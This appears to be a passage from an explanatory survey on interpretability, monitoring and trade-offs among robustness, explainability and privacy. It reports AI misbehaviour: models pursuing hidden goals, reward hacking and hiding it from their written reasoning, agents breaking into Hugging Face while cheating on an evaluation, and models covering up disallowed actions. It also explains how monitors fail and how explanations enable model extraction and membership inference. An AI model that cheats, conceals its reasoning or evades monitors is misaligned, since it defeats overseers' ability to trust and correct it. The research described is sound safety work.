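Newer tests of this kind train a language model to pursue a hidden goal and ask people to find it. In a 2025 test by researchers at Anthropic, three of four teams succeeded. According to *Paper highlights March 25*, a research round-up on the forum LessWrong, the most effective tools were sparse autoencoders, analysis of the training data, and writing the start of the model's answer for it. The team that failed could only use the model as a customer would. The successful teams had access to both its internals and its training data, so their success can't count entirely as evidence for interpretability.

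*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. Its method trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation vector from the original model in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the vector closely. The descriptions need no further labelling, unlike the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

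AI agents equipped with these descriptions beat the baselines on a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. Anthropic also used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test when there was no sign of this in its written output, and the researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

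The descriptions need that kind of checking because the training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. A description can help rebuild the vector and still contain a false detail, or a phrase that means something different to the two copies than to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, but they may still be wrong in places.

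An audit can show that a fault exists much more easily than it can show that there is none. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* asks how much of a model someone would need to understand before ruling out a mechanism for deception. Even after explaining 99.9% of it, they might have missed the part that matters. (The essay suggests that one could then run only the explained part, provided it was still capable enough to be useful.)

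Two of the main research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team made a similar change in 2026.

### Probes and monitors in use

The simplest way to monitor a model's internal activity is a linear probe. Researchers collect the activation vectors h that the model produces on two kinds of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. They fit a linear classifier with score u·h + b, where u is a direction in activation space and b sets the threshold. The probe computes this score as the model runs and raises an alarm when the score is positive. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed h.

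A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses this information or that the probe has found the intended concept. If every dishonest example in the training set was also long, the probe may detect length rather than dishonesty. Superposition can also cause false alarms, since unrelated concepts can overlap with u. Researchers can test a direction by strengthening or weakening it, as they can with a sparse autoencoder's entries.

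Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company cites a serious case from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. It reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and says its probes can detect the behaviour in real time at scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

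Even an accurate probe produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, and a probe catches 95% of these cases but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million tasks, it catches 95 of 100 failures and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A company couldn't sensibly shut down a task at every alarm, but the probe would be very useful for choosing which 1% of tasks to send to a slower, more accurate check.

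Developers can also use internal activity in training. Latent adversarial training applies the attack to activations instead of inputs. If h(x) is the output of an early part of the network and g is the rest, the trainer solves

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ].

Adversarial training can alter a model's activations instead of its inputs. The hope is that a small change to the activations can imitate the effect of an input that no tester has thought of, such as one containing an unknown trigger. In a 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues found that this method usually improved both robustness to new attacks and ordinary performance, compared with adversarial training on inputs. Some of the altered activations may correspond to no possible input, so part of the training may guard against failures that can't happen. The method doesn't require anyone to understand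 what the activations mean, so it is evidence that access to a model's internals helps to defend it, but not that understanding them does.

### What the laboratories say in 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the clearest public account of how a laboratory uses these tools. Anthropic's team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that outside observers may soon see less of what a model is doing, because more of its computation happens without appearing in its text. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators then need to know what led the model to act as it did, and its activations may contain evidence missing from its text.

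Lindsey says that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But he says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caveat carries weight because his team has good reason to promote its own methods, and it is consistent with the arithmetic of false alarms. The tools are useful as an extra check for problems that a reader of the model's output would miss. It is much less clear how many problems they catch, because Lindsey's account describes priorities and doesn't report a controlled test.

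Monitors can also fail under pressure, so good results in ordinary use don't guarantee good results when something works against them.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest explanation to read, and an obvious thing to monitor, but it may leave out what actually determined the answer. Researchers can test this with hints:

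1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, for example a remark that an expert favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in these cases mentions the hint.

This is one of the few tests of faithfulness in which the researchers know part of the right explanation, because they caused the change in the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both mentioned them more often than models that hadn't been trained to reason at length, but their reasoning still usually left out the hint.

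They also trained models in settings where cheating earned a high reward. The models learned to cheat in nearly every case, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time, so someone who read only that reasoning would have missed almost all of the cheating. A probe for reward hacking would be most valuable in this situation, if it works as well as Goodfire reports.

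Written reasoning can still be useful even when the rate is low. A short hint can change a model's answer without requiring any further steps, but a model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down intermediate results. A monitor is therefore more likely to notice a harmful plan that needs many written steps than a single improper influence.

That protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2025 rates at which models mentioned the hints they used therefore don't justify confidence in the written reasoning of 2026 models, even on long tasks, where it used to be most informative. These findings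 don't establish new rates, since a model could solve hard problems silently and still mention every hint it used.

### Which claim has the best support

The best-supported claim is that explanations can reveal a model's faults before it is used. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a real shortcut and confirmed it by editing the images, and Casper and colleagues' generated images helped people identify planted faults more often than they would have by guessing. This evidence only supports using explanations to find faults, because a search that finds none is weak evidence that the model has none.

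Gradient penalties make networks robust, and the ImageNet figures are the most precise in this debate. But those figures mainly support small gradients as a defence, and only the experiment with image edges suggests that the form of an explanation itself matters. Reading a model's internal activity may be the most important use of interpretability, because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. For now, the public evidence for it is mostly case studies and companies' reports on their own tools, so developers should use it alongside other safeguards.

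## Can one system be robust, explainable and reliable at once?

A hospital that buys a program to read scans wants it to withstand tampering, give reasons a radiologist can check, and flag uncertain cases. Developers have methods for each, but a method that improves one property can damage another. Cresswell argues that this happens so often that researchers should stop working on the properties one or two at a time.

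He considers five of these properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification. He takes each of the ten possible pairs in both directions and asks whether a standard method for one property harms the other. He mostly sticks to one technique per property, such as adversarial training for robustness and LIME for explanation. He finds an example of harm in all twenty cases.

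Differentially private training limits each person's influence on a model by clipping large updates and adding noise. People from small or hard-to-predict groups tend to produce the largest updates, so clipping reduces their influence most and the model becomes less accurate for them. LIME explains a model's top answer regardless of the model's confidence in it, so it can make a doubtful diagnosis look well founded. If the model instead outputs a conformal set containing two incompatible diagnoses, someone has to explain why both are included.

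Cresswell says that helpful interactions exist too, but he left them out to show the risks. Anyone who searches a large literature for one harmful example per pair will probably find it, and a search for helpful examples might succeed just as well. For instance, adversarial training makes gradient maps of images clearer. The survey therefore shows that conflicts exist, but not how large or common they are, so it doesn't support Cresswell's conclusion that they are "pervasive".

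His twenty cases also mix two different problems. Adversarial training changes the model, so any drawbacks affect every user. Adding an explanation or a conformal set doesn't change the model's answers, but it gives attackers another output to manipulate or learn from. An owner can restrict an output much more easily than retrain a model.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Researchers have measured robust models' loss of ordinary accuracy better than any other conflict between these goals. Tsipras and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable on certain artificial data, but the loss on photographs has to be measured. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under the strongest known attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 robust models listed on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table combines figures from both, using the leaderboard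 as it stood in April 2026.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Top robust model, no attack | Top robust model, attacked | Best ordinary model, no attack | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% | 33% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 16% |

The robust model is more accurate overall when the share of images attacked exceeds the figure in the last column, assuming the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong.

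How much accuracy a robust network loses on unaltered images depends heavily on which ordinary network it is compared with. RobustBench also lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images, only 1.1 percentage points more than the top robust one. The break-even share is 1.5% against that network, but about 15% using Mądry and colleagues' 2017 figures. The best ordinary models often have different designs and more training data. Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary networks of identical design and found average losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Those averages include weak models from as early as 2018, so they probably overstate what a developer would lose today.

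More data has improved accuracy both with and without an attack. One training method on the leaderboard reached 85.31% without an attack and 57.09% with one. With 20 million synthetic images and a slightly shallower network, the same method reached 92.16% and 67.73%. The images come from diffusion models, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still treats adversarial training on such images as the state of the art. On ImageNet, training on a huge web dataset raised the record accuracy under attack by 11.4 points, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). The leaderboard may therefore understate what larger-scale training can achieve on ImageNet.

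Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the top CIFAR-10 network, and theirs is the paper to read first on what scale can buy. They used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to gain about three points over the previous record. They also trained many smaller networks and fitted the formula

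loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E fall as the synthetic images become more realistic. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what the record took. Nobody should trust the exact figure after such a long extrapolation, but it is good evidence that scale alone won't solve the problem soon.

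Human performance was also about 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the participants. So about 10 of the 26 points between the top network and a perfect score may be unattainable.

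Leaderboard figures can also overstate a defence's robustness. The second network on the CIFAR-10 list adds an operation called MeanSparse to the top network. It scored 75.28% under the standard attacks but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation. The ImageNet model in the table also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% comes from the standard attacks alone.

Another way to reduce the accuracy lost in making a system robust is to combine an ordinary network with a robust one. One such pair on the CIFAR-10 list correctly classifies 95.19% of unaltered images and 69.71% of attacked ones, so it is more accurate than the listed ordinary network even without an attack. The combined system is more complicated, because an explanation has to cover both networks and the rule that mixes them.

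### Explanations that give the model away

The conflict between openness and security is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose a lender scores applicants by f(x) = w·x + b, where x has d features, and a competitor wants to copy the model. If the lender returns only scores, the competitor can do so as follows.

1. Submit an input of all zeros. The score is b.
2. Submit an input with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere. The score is b + w₁, which gives w₁.
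3. Do the same for each of the other features.

Recovering w and b from scores takes d + 1 queries. No method can do it in fewer for every such model, since there are d + 1 unknown numbers and each score supplies one equation. If the lender also returns the input gradient, one query reveals w, and its score gives b = f(x) − w·x. For a linear classifier of 784-pixel digits, this explanation cuts the number of queries from 785 to one.

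In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) extended this result to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The gradient of such a network is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are switched on, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. If two inputs differ only in whether one unit is on, subtracting their gradients gives all d numbers in that unit's contribution at once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that recovering a network with h hidden units takes a number of gradient queries that grows as h log h. With labels alone, the number grows at least as fast as d times h.

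Gradients also leak information about deep networks, though less completely. Milli and colleagues needed 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries to build a 95% accurate copy of a convolutional digit classifier. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

Counterfactual explanations leak information about the model in a similar way. For a linear classifier, the step from an input to its nearest counterfactual points in the same direction as the weight vector w or in the opposite direction. Pachl and colleagues describe later work in which Aïvodji and colleagues used 250 queries with counterfactuals to build copies that agreed with the original on more than 90% of cases. Someone with a good copy can develop attacks on it and then try them on the original.

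Explanations may also reveal facts about people. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that a person was treated for a rare disease. Shokri and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations make such attacks easier. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, and their gradients then vary less from feature to feature. An attacker can therefore guess "member" whenever the variance falls below a threshold. Pachl and colleagues report that gradient-based explanations carried a significant risk on tabular data but not on images.

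The small classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) shows why this can work. The gradient of its probability is p(1 − p)w, where p is the probability of "yes". At a confidence of 0.99, the gradient is about 15 times smaller than at 0.82. But in this model the size of the gradient depends only on the confidence, so if the system already reports its confidence, the explanation adds nothing to the attack.

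Later attacks don't depend on gradients. Pawelczyk and colleagues inferred membership from the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual. This worked best on overfitted models. Goethals and colleagues showed that a counterfactual can identify a real person if it contains enough details to match against other sources, so they proposed counterfactuals that each fit at least k people. Robustness can add to the problem. In a test that Cresswell cites, all six adversarial defences made membership inference more successful.

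### Why secrecy is a weak defence

Keeping explanations secret does little to stop an attacker determined to copy a model. In the digit example, secrecy adds 784 queries, which a script can submit in minutes. The same method of changing one input at a time lets an attacker estimate the gradient of a deep network at any point, and *SoK* describes attacks that copy models by estimating gradients from predictions alone. A model that is safe only while nobody sees its explanations would fail against an adaptive attack anyway.

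People affected by a decision also have a claim to know the reasons for it. Someone refused a loan can't correct a wrong income figure, or challenge an unlawful criterion, without knowing what counted against them. Pachl and colleagues conclude that explanations are too beneficial to give up. They recommend deciding in advance who needs which details, and restricting the most revealing ones to authorised staff. A bank could then give each applicant the main reasons for the decision on their application without letting anyone request exact gradients for invented applicants.

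This reply is convincing about copied models, but it doesn't answer the privacy problem. Even if a developer makes a model strong enough to withstand publication, the patient records in its training data must stay secret. Differentially private training would help, but Cresswell cites experiments in which it severely reduced the faithfulness of explanations across many models and kinds of data. The conflict between privacy and explanation looks like the hardest one here to resolve.

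Auditors can receive more access to a system than the public does, which avoids part of the conflict. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied the information they received. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups. Access to hidden layers was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. The target models in both experiments were small classifiers, so the amounts may not apply to large systems. Still, the results suggest that regulators should decide what an audit is for before deciding how much a company must reveal.

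In practice, companies often set those limits. Goyal and colleagues write that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved.

### What law and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be both transparent and secure. Under Article 13, they must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, and their instructions must state how accurate, robust and secure the systems are. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The threats it names include poisoned data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

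The two articles conflict less than they might seem to, because Article 13 is about informing the organisations that use a system, which can agree to keep details confidential. (Article 86 separately gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.) But the Act doesn't specify how much accuracy a developer may give up for robustness, or how faithful an explanation must be. The word "appropriate" leaves those choices to developers, standards bodies and eventually courts.

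Neither article applies yet. An amending law, dated to July 2026 by the law firm Cooley, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. The hospital therefore faces the same requirements about eight months after the lender.

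In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including reliability, security, explainability and privacy, and warns that treating them one by one won't make a system trustworthy. It says that organisations should expect trade-offs, such as between interpretability and privacy, and settle them openly and according to context. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, adds that a system optimised only for accuracy tends to be less robust and less fair, while one optimised for robustness may be less accurate. Both documents support Cresswell's advice to rank the properties before building a system and then measure the effect of every change on all of them, but neither specifies how much of one property to give up for another.

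### Building and scoring several properties together

Some designs provide more than one property from the start. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. If both are measured by Euclidean length, no change to the input shorter than

(top score − second score) / (√2·L)

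can alter the answer. With scores of 3 and 2 and L = 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.71. One ordinary run of the network provides this certificate, whereas a verifier needs a long search and randomised smoothing needs many noisy copies.

A two-class version, the signed distance classifier, is trained to output a score F(x) whose size equals the distance from x to the decision boundary. If training succeeds, a step of length |F(x)| lands on the nearest boundary point when taken along the gradient for a negative score or against it for a positive one. The network then provides an answer, a guarantee and the smallest counterfactual. The guarantee doesn't show whether the answer is right, since a confidently wrong prediction can have a large certificate. The approach also doesn't yet extend well to language models. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau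 and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

Other researchers score existing systems on several properties. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) audited explanations of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features. They scored each combination of model and explanation method on stability under small random noise (R) and on fidelity, or faithfulness (F), then averaged the two to get a Trust Score. "Robustness" in the title refers to the stability of explanations under random noise, so a high score is not evidence that the model resists attacks.

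Very different systems can get almost the same Trust Score.

| Model, explained with SHAP | Stability R | Fidelity F | Trust Score | If R counts for 70% | If R counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.871 | 0.727 |
| Regularised neural network | 0.748 | 0.866 | 0.807 | 0.783 | 0.831 |

With equal weights, XGBoost and the regularised network have similar Trust Scores, but either can score clearly higher depending on which property the user weights more heavily. The Trust Score also does not include accuracy. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.992 and the regularised network 0.888, where AUC measures how well a model separates the classes and 1 is perfect.

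Part of XGBoost's high stability may come from explanations that contain no information. For some cases SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero, and the researchers added a tiny constant to each feature so that they could compute R, which left every feature with the same importance.

The fidelity score has a more serious fault. To compute it, Ralinirina and colleagues replace the k features that an explanation ranks highest with their averages and calculate

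F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|.

F is only 0.11 when removing the features cuts the output from 0.9 to 0.1, which shows that they mattered, but it is 1 when the output stays at 0.9 and the features made no difference. As printed, the formula gives higher scores to explanations that highlight irrelevant features, although the paper interprets a high F as a sign of faithfulness. The published numbers fit the formula, since F mostly falls as the researchers remove more features. LIME's explanations of the unregularised neural network looked excellent by this measure at k = 3, with an F of 0.984, but that means removing the three "most important" features changed the output by under 2%. Readers could not detect this problem from the Trust Score alone.

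For a similar reason, Bunzel plots accuracy under attack against accuracy without an attack, rather than merging the two into one number. Cresswell suggests doing this with every property that matters, to find the systems that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. He leaves this to future work. It would require measuring several properties of the same system, but the best current figures for attack resistance, faithful explanations and conformal sets come from different networks.

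Even when one system is scored on all three properties, the separate scores can mislead because the properties may not hold for the same cases. Suppose that a scan classifier resists attack on 80% of scans, explains its answer faithfully on 80% and includes the right diagnosis in its conformal set on 80%. All three could hold on as many as 80% of scans or as few as 40%, depending on how far the failures overlap. Robust accuracy avoids this problem for two properties by counting an image only if the answer is both correct and stable. A joint benchmark could count a scan only if its explanation and conformal set also pass their own tests.
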